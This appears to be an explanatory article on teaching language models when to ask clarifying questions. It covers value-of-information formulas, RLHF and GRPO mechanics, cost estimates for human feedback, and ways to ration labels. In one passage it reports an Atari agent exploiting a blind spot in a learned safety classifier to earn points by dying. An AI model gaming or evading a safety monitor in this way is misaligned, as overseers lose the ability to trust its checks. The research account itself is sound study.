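# Teaching AI models when to ask: the cost of human feedback during training and how far automated signals can replace it

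## When a question is worth asking, and how models are trained to ask

In work on language models, clarification means asking the user for missing information before answering or acting. The need arises from underspecified requests, which leave out something the assistant needs in order to do what the user wants. The assistant can act on the most likely interpretation or ask a clarifying question, and either can be a mistake. The aim is calibrated clarification, in which the assistant asks if and only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. Teaching this takes many answers, because a single training run can include tens of thousands of practice conversations, and a person or an automated system has to answer the assistant's questions in each.

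Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example in which a user with a company's financial table asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", the past losses that the company may set against later taxable profits. The table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019, so an assistant that answers at once has to guess the year. If it guesses wrong, it has under-asked, and the user gets a confident figure with no hint that there was another candidate. If the user had written "in 2019", a question about the year would have been over-asking, because it would only have wasted a turn.

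Prompting alone tends to make a model ask too little or too much. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,952 questions from PACIFIC, a dataset about financial tables in which 16% of the questions are ambiguous. When the prompt only requested an answer, the model never asked anything. When the prompt told it to ask first, it asked every time, and the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.31 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. When a third prompt let the model choose, it asked about clear questions slightly more often (41%) than ambiguous ones (33%).

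Larger models have the same problem. *LHAW* (2026) studied long tasks with details deliberately removed and used a judge model (a model that scores another model's output) to classify the questions AI agents asked. Among trials with at least one question, the judge flagged over-clarifying in 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and under-clarifying in 31% for Google's Gemini models. Across all models, the under-clarifying share rose from 26% to 48% in trials where the task failed, though a hard task could cause both the under-clarifying and the failure.

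### How often users say too little

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figure for how often incomplete requests lead to problems. The Stanford group analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A model labelled each conversation, and the researchers saw only aggregated results. Friction, defined as anything that impedes or slows the user's progress toward a goal, appeared in 49.7% of the sample. In 18.8% of the conversations with friction, the only source was that the user said too little. In another 42.0%, the user said too little and the model then misread the request. So about 30% of all conversations hit friction that began at least partly with an incomplete request.

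The 30% includes clarification loops, so a well-judged question from the assistant can count towards it, and the figure is not a failure rate. Many of these conversations also recovered. When users directly repaired the misunderstanding, which was their most common response, the outcome was productive 61.8% of the time. The figure also misses wrong guesses that the user never notices, because they leave no friction in the transcript. The researchers checked the labels only lightly, refining the labelling prompt for each measure until it matched their own labels on ten public conversations.

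An older study, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), classified more than 23% of 600 queries from the OpenAssistant dataset as severely underspecified. This figure counts requests and the previous figure counts mishaps, so their rough agreement means little, but the problem isn't rare by either measure.

### The value of asking

Decision theorists worked out the relevant quantity long before there were language models. A piece of information is worth whatever improvement it brings to the decision that follows. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply this to clarification: the value of a question is the expected result after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via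 Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also subtract what the exchange costs the user. Put together,

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,q,o]\Big] \;-\; \max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h] \;-\; c(q)$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $q$ the question, $o$ the user's answer, $y$ any output the assistant could produce, $U(y)$ the worth of that output to the user, and $c(q)$ the cost of the interruption. The first term averages over the answers the user might give and lets the assistant pick its best output after each. The second is the best it can do without asking. The assistant should ask when $V(q)$ is above zero.

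In the earlier financial table example, suppose a correct figure scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, asking a question subtracts 0.1, and the user's reply always settles which year is meant. Asking then scores 0.9, however confident the assistant was beforehand. If the assistant is 70% confident in one year, acting without asking scores 0.7 on average, so asking gains 0.2. At 95% confidence, acting scores 0.95 on average, so asking loses 0.05. The two options score the same at 90% confidence.

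The 90% break-even holds only for these particular numbers. If the figure is going into a tax filing and a wrong one does harm, worth −1 instead of 0, then acting at confidence $p$ yields an expected value of $2p-1$ and the break-even rises to 95%. Users only partly compensate for higher stakes by writing more precise prompts. Shao and colleagues found that prompts for high-stakes tasks scored about 21% higher for precision than prompts for low-stakes ones.

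Some doubts are also not worth resolving, however unsure the model is. Pranav and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table, and both answers would reduce its uncertainty. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared choosing questions to reduce uncertainty with choosing them to improve the final result. They used ambiguous factual questions, the small model Llama-3.1-8B and a simulated user (a model given the user's true intent). The version of their system that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty asked about nine per conversation at its largest budget and scored 0.54 for correctness. The version that chose them to improve the final result scored 0.55 with 5.6 questions, a negligible gain in correctness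 that took less of the user's time.

A user may also be able to correct a wrong first attempt by saying "no, the other year". Suppose a correction lowers the score by 0.1, as a question does, and the wrong attempt does no damage. At 70% confidence, an assistant that acts scores 1 when it is right and 0.9 when it needs correcting, which averages 0.97, compared with 0.9 for asking. Acting scores higher because it loses the 0.1 only after a mistake, while asking loses it every time. So the case for asking is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo or hard for the user to spot. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct the assistant, their method was the only one in the comparison that needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

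If interrupting the user carries no penalty, guessing is never better than asking. In the example, asking would then yield 1, which no guess can beat. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this in general. After hearing the answer, the assistant can still choose the output that looked best beforehand, and that output's value, averaged over the answers the user might give, is unchanged. Asking therefore loses nothing on average, and it helps whenever a possible answer would make another output better. The proof assumes that the assistant revises its beliefs correctly and picks the best output available, which real models often fail to do. For example, the Qwen model that always asked did worse than the one that never asked.

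If the reward, the number that training tries to increase, depends only on the final result, guessing never earns more than asking a question and using the answer well. An assistant that asks about everything can therefore earn the maximum. Designers have to account for the burden of interrupting the user through a penalty, a cap on questions or an ambiguity label, which is a mark in the dataset that records whether a request needs clarification.

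Instead of being trained when to ask, an assistant can estimate the value of asking at every turn, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system does. For factual questions, the system listed five guesses at the user's intent, drafted five clarifying questions and simulated a reply to each question under each guess, for a total of 25 replies per decision. On a household-planning benchmark, a version of the method satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it used about a fifth as many questions. All the users were simulated. The result seriously challenges the case for training, but the system must repeat the computation at every turn, whereas a trained model could in principle make the same judgement in one pass. General-purpose reasoning did not produce this judgement in GPT-5.4-mini, which asked very few questions once the researchers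 raised its reasoning effort above "low".

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most methods for training a model to ask adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human feedback here means any signal from people used in training, whether ratings, comparisons, answers to questions, or recorded behaviour. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the version used to train InstructGPT. Hired labellers wrote examples of good replies, and the existing model, GPT-3, learned to imitate them. The labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter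 GPT-3.

Comparisons do most of the work because people find it easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard model of such a choice. If the reward model scores two replies $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A labeller who compares a direct answer with a clarifying question sees nothing of what the question would have led to, which puts questions at a disadvantage.

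The reinforcement-learning step is a loop. The model generates rollouts, each a complete attempt or conversation, and a reward model, automatic checker or other scorer assigns each one a reward. An update then changes the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less so, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The loop then repeats with the updated model. A fixed archive of conversations cannot fully replace live answers because, as the model changes, it asks questions that are not in the archive.

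An update needs some standard for what counts as a high score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets one by generating several rollouts of the same prompt and scoring them against each other. Earlier practice used a separate model to estimate the expected score, and dropping it saves a good deal of computation. The quantity that drives the update, the advantage of rollout $i$, is

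$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for a group of $G$ rollouts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with five answers to one maths problem, three correct (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.6. Correct answers stand 0.4 above it and wrong ones 0.6 below, and division by the standard deviation, about 0.49, turns these into advantages of roughly +0.8 and −1.2.

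Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when a model is being trained to ask for clarification. Suppose the assistant with 70% confidence asks in half the rollouts in each group and guesses the likelier year in the other half. For 70% of such requests the guess is right, so guessing earns 1 and asking earns 0.9. For the other 30%, guessing earns 0 and asking still earns 0.9. If the update only subtracts the mean, the large gains from asking outweigh the small losses, and on average the update correctly favours asking. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, with +1 for the better choice and −1 for the worse. Because guessing is the better choice in 70% of groups, the update then pushes the assistant towards guessing, even though asking earns 0.2 more on average. Pranav and colleagues leave the division out. Li and colleagues keep it but add a bonus for asking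 about ambiguous requests that is large enough to outweigh a lucky guess.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward-driven signal. If no rollout in a group contains a question, the update cannot reinforce asking, however the rewards vary. This is a real risk, since Li and colleagues' models still asked nothing on the PACIFIC test questions after learning to imitate example dialogues. After reinforcement learning, the larger model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and about 26% of the clear ones.

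### Three places for people, and their stand-ins

Before training, people write example replies, compare outputs and label ambiguity. The automated substitute is AI feedback, which consists of ratings or comparisons that a model produces. During training, people can answer the questions the assistant asks in rollouts. A simulated user can answer them instead, usually with the full intent in its prompt, while the assistant sees only the incomplete request. Judge models also supply rewards at this stage. After training, people evaluate the finished assistant. Judge models can do much of this evaluation, often on conversations with simulated users, though Liu and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard.

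Pranav and colleagues started with detailed descriptions of photographs that people had produced for an existing dataset. A model split each description into separate details, the procedure hid between 1 and 15 of them, and a model rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, had to recover the hidden details by asking questions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played the user and could see the whole description. It also judged what share of the hidden details appeared in the assistant's final description, and that share was the reward. The reward included no penalty for asking questions. Instead, the researchers allowed exactly one question per hidden detail, so the assistant practised what to ask but not when to stop. Each training update used 256 conversations, 32 for each of 8 requests, and no person answered questions in any of them. After training, 76 participants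 worked with the trained and untrained assistants over 456 sessions and decided for themselves when they had answered enough questions.

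## Working out what human input costs inside a training run

People who label data in advance can work at their own pace, and their labels stay usable as long as the dataset does. During reinforcement learning, people have to answer the assistant's questions while it keeps changing, and old answers may not fit its new questions. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, the assistant asked questions such as "What color are the lanterns?" before training. After training, it asked more often what the background or the scene should include, which a stored answer of "red" doesn't answer. The run also has to wait for people, because the assistant cannot continue a conversation until someone replies, and the training program cannot compute the next update until every conversation in the batch is over.

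Comparing finished replies is much less demanding than answering clarifying questions live. The rater judges text that already exists, and a reward model can then learn from these judgements to score replies that nobody has rated. The answer to a clarifying question is part of the rollout itself, so a reward model cannot supply it. Most known methods for reducing human effort were designed for comparisons and help much less with live answers.

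### The bill for one small run

The settings of Pranav and colleagues' experiment with image requests allow an estimate of what the same training run would cost with people in place of the simulated user. The researchers planned for up to 300 updates, each using 8 requests and 32 conversations per request:

$$300 \times 8 \times 32 = 76{,}800 \text{ conversations}$$

In their later study with human participants, a session on one image averaged 440 seconds with the trained assistant and 534 with the untrained one, or about 487 overall. Participants earned $12 an hour. At that speed and wage, the 76,800 conversations for training one small model on one task would take about 10,400 hours and cost about $125,000.

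This figure is a new estimate that combines Pranav and colleagues' training settings with their participants' times, and they do not give it themselves. It is an upper bound on the training conversations because a run may stop early. They trained two versions of the assistant, one with a simulated user who answered everything and one with a simulated user who could lose patience. The same arithmetic gives the following totals.

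| Stopping point | Conversations | Hours of human time | Wages in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version with the patient user (219 updates) | 56,064 | 7,600 | 91,000 |
| End of the run with the patient user (283 updates) | 72,448 | 9,800 | 118,000 |
| Planned maximum (300 updates) | 76,800 | 10,400 | 125,000 |
| Both runs together (583 updates) | 149,248 | 20,200 | 242,000 |

The 91,000 dollar estimate is too low, because nobody could tell at update 219 that the model was at its best. The researchers found the best version by saving the model every five updates and testing each saved version on 111 further requests. If people played the users, those tests would take 6,660 conversations, or another 900 hours.

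The session length is the least reliable number in the calculation. Participants studied a photograph, wrote their own opening request (the median was 74 words) and answered about four questions. In training, the request already existed, but the assistant asked about eight questions on average. Having the request already written would shorten a session and the extra questions would lengthen it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. If the session length is off by a third in either direction, the bill would still be between roughly 80,000 and 170,000 dollars.

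The delay may be harder to accept than the wages. With twenty seats staffed around the clock, the work would take about three weeks. Twenty people working ordinary 40-hour weeks would need three months. The shortest possible schedule has 256 people working at once, one for each conversation in an update, and still takes about 40 hours, because each of the 300 updates takes 487 seconds.

Forty hours is also too low, because each update has to wait for the slowest conversation, not the average one. A quarter of the sessions in the human study lasted longer than 10.3 minutes, so about 64 of 256 simultaneous conversations would still be going at that point while the other participants waited. If the slowest conversation in each update took 20 minutes, the run would last 100 hours, and paying participants for waiting would more than double the wage bill.

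### What the wages leave out

*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) divides the cost of training data into labelling, curation, computing, delay and risk. The 125,000 dollars covers only part of the labelling. It assumes that any attentive English speaker can do the task, but training a tax or medical assistant would need people who know the field. At 100 dollars an hour, the same 10,400 hours would cost just over a million dollars.

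Recruiting participants adds to the cost. Each person in the human study completed six sessions, so a full run would need 12,800 people at that rate. They would all first have to read instructions and pass a comprehension test, as the study's participants did, and paying each of them the same 2-dollar bonus would add 25,600 dollars. People also drop out or take too long. Pranav and colleagues kept the data of 76 of 79 participants, whereas their simulated user failed to reply in only ten of roughly 150,000 training conversations.

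A team that reserves machines for the whole run also pays for them while people type. Over the three weeks with twenty people, every 10 dollars an hour of reserved hardware adds about 5,200 dollars, most of it for idle time. A team that pays only for the computing it uses can avoid the cost of idle time.

Fatigue is a problem even when there is enough money to pay participants. Each update compares 32 conversations about the same request. One person answering in all 32 would spend more than four hours on a single picture, and would probably start volunteering details that the assistant hasn't asked about. If 32 different people answer, some will be more patient or talkative than others, and the update may reinforce a mediocre question because a generous participant answered it. Pranav and colleagues could avoid this by giving their impatient simulated user the same patience limit in all 32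 conversations. Real people set their own limits, and in the human study they gave a median of three answers per session, although the assistant could ask up to fifteen questions.

When people have to judge the assistant's behaviour as well as answer its questions, their disagreements add to the cost. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 language-model responses to mental-health messages on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A value near 1 means the raters agree, a value near 0 means the scores depend mostly on who is rating, and 0.40 is a common minimum. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where consistent labels matter most.

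The usual remedy is to hire several raters and average their scores. Using three raters per conversation would raise the cost from $125,000 to $375,000. Averaging works when the errors are random, but these psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one prioritized safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Adding raters would make the average more precise, but possibly no psychiatrist would defend it. Three raters are too few to show how common such splits are in the profession. Still, Jafari and colleagues suspect that the psychiatrists disagreed partly over how directive a model should be, which is close to the choice between asking a question and acting.

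Training can also put the people who take part at risk. A clumsy question about a photograph wastes a minute of someone's time, but a half-trained assistant can do real damage when it talks to a person in distress or edits someone's files. Someone has to supervise that work, and their pay adds to the cost of the training run.

### Early ways of rationing human feedback

Researchers were dealing with the cost of human feedback well before chatbots. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained spoken dialogue systems on user ratings, which they called unreliable and costly to collect. Their system learned a reward model alongside the dialogue behaviour and used active learning, in which the learner selects which cases people should label. This cut annotation costs and made the system less sensitive to careless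 ratings. Su and colleagues also pointed out that the problem eases if the user's intent is known in advance. It is known for simulated users, but not in most real applications.

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a reward model to limit how much human feedback training needed. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices and scored everything else the agent did. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Since labour already cost about as much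 as computing, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

Contractors made the comparisons while the agent trained, so the agent never had to stop and wait for them. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds. At 4 seconds and 12 dollars an hour, 76,800 comparisons would cost about 1,000 dollars, less than a hundredth of the price of 76,800 clarifying conversations. Comparisons of long written replies take longer, but they would still cost far less than the conversations. If people took part in only 1% of the clarifying conversations, the wages would fall to about 1,250 dollars, but something else would have to answer the assistant in the other 99%.

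Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the goal, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips had not shown. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training, though they let the rate of queries fall by about half each time the training time doubled. Contractors did not keep to this schedule, and on most of the Atari games their labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer automatic ones. Labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and their uneven pace may all have made the human labels less effective.

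The clearest early warning about cost came from Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake, even early in training. A person watched every frame of an Atari game, slowed down for the purpose, and blocked disastrous moves. After about four hours, a classifier that had learned from the person's decisions took over. The human time $C$ is

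$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe and 120 catastrophes were enough, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. An agent that behaved this well from the start would have needed 110 days of supervision to produce the same 120 examples. For a harder game that takes 100 million frames to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

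The same arithmetic applies to clarification. Only 16% of the questions in PACIFIC, the financial question set in Li and colleagues' experiments, are ambiguous, so a person reading them at random goes through about six to find each ambiguous one. As the assistant improves, it makes fewer mistakes about when to ask, so people spend a growing share of their time on conversations that teach it nothing.

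Saunders and colleagues also had trouble with their automated replacement in the game Road Runner. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment, which the classifier was supposed to prevent. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the classifier failed to detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A substitute for human judgement can therefore fail late in a run after seeming reliable for a long time, and a few minutes of careful human work can help more than many hours of routine labelling.

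### Choosing the most informative comparisons

If people can make only a few thousand comparisons, it makes sense to spend them where the outcome is in doubt. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, developed a method called Swiss InfoGain, after the chess tournaments in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It starts with random pairs and gives every item a provisional rating. In each later round it estimates the probability $p$ that one item beats another and ranks the possible pairs by

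$$IG = p\,(1-p)$$

The product of the two outcomes' probabilities is largest, at 0.25, when both are equally likely. It falls to 0.09 when one outcome is 90% likely, and to about 0.01 when one is 99% likely. People judge the most informative pairs, the ratings change, and the method chooses again until no informative pairs remain.

The researchers tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 simulated items with known hidden values and measured how closely each method's ratings matched those values. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard approach, which draws pairs at random, needed more than 17,500 to do better, and a full round-robin count needed more than 15,000. Swiss InfoGain therefore used about 86% fewer comparisons than the standard approach and 83% fewer than the round-robin.

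No person judged any of these pairs, which matters more than usual here because the method selects close calls, and real raters find those slow and tiring. If two psychiatrists disagree on principle, the estimated probability stays near one half however often they vote, and the method would keep sending them the same pair. It also ranks a fixed set of items, while an assistant in training produces new ones after every update.

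Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) addressed the problem of the changing model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in several ways. The offline version used only choices between replies from the starting model. The most efficient version updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, and selected replies to compare based on how uncertain the reward model was. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the offline version with 200,000. The researchers expect a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation.

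A larger reward model trained on real preferences made the "human" choices and also judged the final results. Asghari and colleagues therefore show that their method learns one consistent judge's preferences very efficiently, but people who disagree with each other may be harder to learn from. The tenfold saving also combines frequent updates, a changed training rule and better selection, so it is weak evidence of how much selection alone saves.

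Other results suggest that selection alone may contribute little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in online training of models with up to 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection barely raised how often judge models preferred the result, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh replies are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it well.

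The method they tested first picked the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality, whereas Swiss InfoGain picks those with the smallest. So the negative result does not rule out other selection rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several rules by training the same base model on the data each produced. Random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, and a rule called MaxMin raised it by 0.111. But MaxMin did worse than random pairs on the benchmark for following precise instructions, so the better rule depends on what the model is supposed to learn.

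Christiano and colleagues also had mixed results. They sent people the clips on which three copies of the reward model disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked less well than choosing clips at random. They wrote that a better rule would use the expected value of the information, which also determines whether a clarifying question is worth asking.

All these comparisons of selection rules used automatic labels, so they measure savings in labels, not in human hours. For live questions, a selection rule can at best choose which conversations go to a person. The person's answer still takes just as long to arrive, and the rule does nothing to make it fit the questions the assistant will ask after the next update.

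### Collecting answers in batches

The other common way to save is to collect labels in large batches, so that raters work through a queue while the machines do something else. Asghari and colleagues included a version that gathered 400 batches of 64 choices, retrained the model from the start, and then gathered the next 400 on replies from the improved model. A run with 200,000 choices then pauses for people about eight times. Their most efficient version needs fewer than 20,000 choices but consults the judge after every 64, which means about 300 pauses. These pauses are negligible with an automatic judge, but a team using human raters has to choose between paying for more labels and spending more time waiting.

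Batches work for comparisons because the comparisons are independent, but in a clarifying conversation each question depends on the last answer. A team could run all 256 conversations to their first question, send the questions to a pool of people, and resume when the answers are in. With eight questions per conversation, each update would need eight rounds of waiting, and a run of 300 updates would need 2,400. The total wait would be nearly 17 days if each round takes ten minutes, or six and a half years if the pool answers overnight. Some conversations in the published run had as many as fifteen questions, so the number of rounds would be higher.

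A team could also let training continue while people are still answering, and use each conversation when it is finished. The assistant will have changed by then, so the update has to correct for the difference. The standard correction weights each piece of the assistant's text by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Pranav and colleagues' training rule includes this weight, although it stayed at about 1 in their runs because they used every conversation immediately. The correction becomes less reliable as the two models diverge. This approach also saves only machine time, since people still have to answer every question.

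Doing the human work before the run reduces the hours it takes. In Pranav and colleagues' experiment, people wrote each photo description once. The training set had 290 descriptions, so a full run of 76,800 conversations would use each one about 265 times. A team can save more hours by having a model label the data, though the labels then carry that model's biases. It can also save hours by learning from people who already use a finished product and answer its questions for their own reasons.

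## Deciding who labels a good question: people, a model or a simulated next turn

Raters usually compare replies before the user has answered any clarifying question, so paying for more human ratings would not by itself teach an assistant to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models tend to guess. A direct answer looks more complete than a clarifying question, even when the answer assumes something about the user.

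Zhang and colleagues use the example request "Who is the highest paid football player?" Two of three raters mean soccer, and the third means American football. The assistant offers two direct answers (the soccer player Cristiano Ronaldo and the quarterback Joe Burrow) and two clarifying questions (one about the sport and one about the time period). Zhang and colleagues count how many raters each reply satisfies, both when the raters first see it and after they have answered the clarifying question and seen the assistant's next reply.

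| Reply | Raters satisfied on sight | Raters satisfied after the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo | 2 | 2 |
| Joe Burrow | 1 | 1 |
| Question about the sport | 0 | 3 |
| Question about the time period | 0 | 2 |

When raters judge the replies on sight, Ronaldo wins with two votes out of three. If 3,000 raters split the same way, he would get 2,000 votes and the question about the sport would still get none, so more labels would only make the wrong result more certain. Comparing replies in pairs hardly helps. The American football fan would probably prefer the question to an answer naming a soccer player, but the other two raters would still choose Ronaldo. A reward model fitted to this two-to-one ratio scores Ronaldo ln 2, or about 0.7 points, higher than the question, and training then pushes the assistant towards guessing.

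After the next turn, asking about the sport leads to answers that satisfy every rater. Asking about the time period satisfies only two, because a user who replies "currently" gets the answer Ronaldo whichever sport they meant. Rating the answers after the next turn therefore also helps tell a useful question from a useless one.

### Labelling a question by its result

In the version of the method designed for people, each rater answers every candidate question, reads the assistant's next reply and checks whether it is the answer they expected. The score of a question $q$ is the share of users who end up with the right answer:

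$$s(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i=y_i\big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of users, $y_i$ the answer that user $i$ expects, and $\hat y_i$ the answer the assistant gives after hearing that user's reply to $q$. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. If a question and a direct answer have equal scores, the direct answer is preferred.

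With six candidate questions and four users, people would have to go through 24 short exchanges to label one request. Zhang and colleagues simulated the exchanges instead. They started from Google search queries that several people had answered from Wikipedia years earlier, and treated each distinct answer as one user. A model wrote each user's reply to each question, the assistant's answering model responded, and a program checked that response against the expected answer.

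The researchers trained three small models to imitate example questions written by GPT-4, then used direct preference optimization to teach them to favour the higher-scoring of their own questions. The test set was 1,960 queries from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked ambiguous queries and listed the answer to each interpretation. The 1,172 ambiguous queries had 3.7 answers each on average. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. A score is high only if the assistant finds most of the expected answers and adds few wrong ones.

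| How the assistant learned | Assistant turns | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, simulated next turn | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, imitation only | 1.1–1.4 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, simulated next turn | 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

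Among the assistants that always ask, labels from the simulated next turn beat labels from the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. That is a fair-sized gain, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the next turn. The reward model had already been trained on 3.8 million comparisons of other models' replies, and it was not given the expected answers, which the simulated labels depend on. A cleaner test would have had raters judge the same questions without the next turn. The scoring method also matters. When the researchers used the next turn but scored a question by how probable it made the expected answers, Llama 2 did slightly worse than with the reward model (27.2).

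Asking also helped on questions with only one accepted answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Hints in the simulated user's replies could also explain the gain. The simulated user had access to the answer, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained it word for word, a reply can narrow the search without stating the answer. Every method of this kind also faces the problem of how closely simulated replies resemble real ones.

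The method taught the models what to ask much better than when to ask. When the Llama 2 assistant could choose whether to ask, it answered 44% of the requests directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random at the same rate. Its choices matched the human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choice. A separate model trained only to decide whether to ask matched them 59.0% of the time, but its final answers scored slightly lower, at 23.9. Matching the labels more often doesn't necessarily improve the answers, because a question about an ambiguous request is useless if the assistant can't answer correctly even after the reply.

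One reason may be that the label barely penalizes interrupting the user. If 19 of 20 users mean soccer, asking still beats guessing by 20 to 19, even though the question wastes 19 people's time. The tie-break in favour of direct answers is too weak a penalty to teach a model to ask only when the ambiguity justifies it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two sources of example questions. Half came from interpretations that human annotators had listed, and half from the different answers Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. Questions based on Llama 2's answers worked better for Llama 2 (28.3 against 25.9) and slightly better for the other two models. Annotators list what is ambiguous to people, which may not match the model's uncertainty. Using both sources gave the best results for all three models, but doubled the number of examples.

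### Did preference training make models ask less?

If single-turn labels put questions at a disadvantage, preference training should change how models ask. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* by training the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral in two stages, first to imitate example dialogues and then on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons labelled by a model. They saved ten versions at each stage, had each version continue real emotional-support conversations, and measured whether it asked for clarification at the same points as the human supporters. Imitation made no difference to this agreement, but preference training lowered it, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement.

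One possible explanation is that UltraFeedback's labels penalize clarifying questions. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. But this count covers every kind of question, including offers of further help, so it is only a rough indication.

Preference training made the timing of Mistral's questions less human, but the experiment leaves open whether it made them rarer. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of Mistral's messages after imitation and 0.9% after preference training, with margins of error nearly as large as the figures. Human supporters asked them in about 3% of messages. Shaikh and colleagues found clearer evidence of a decline in Llama models trained on human preferences, so the problem is not limited to labels from models. Clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements became 7% less frequent on average after reinforcement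 learning and 12% less frequent after direct preference optimization.

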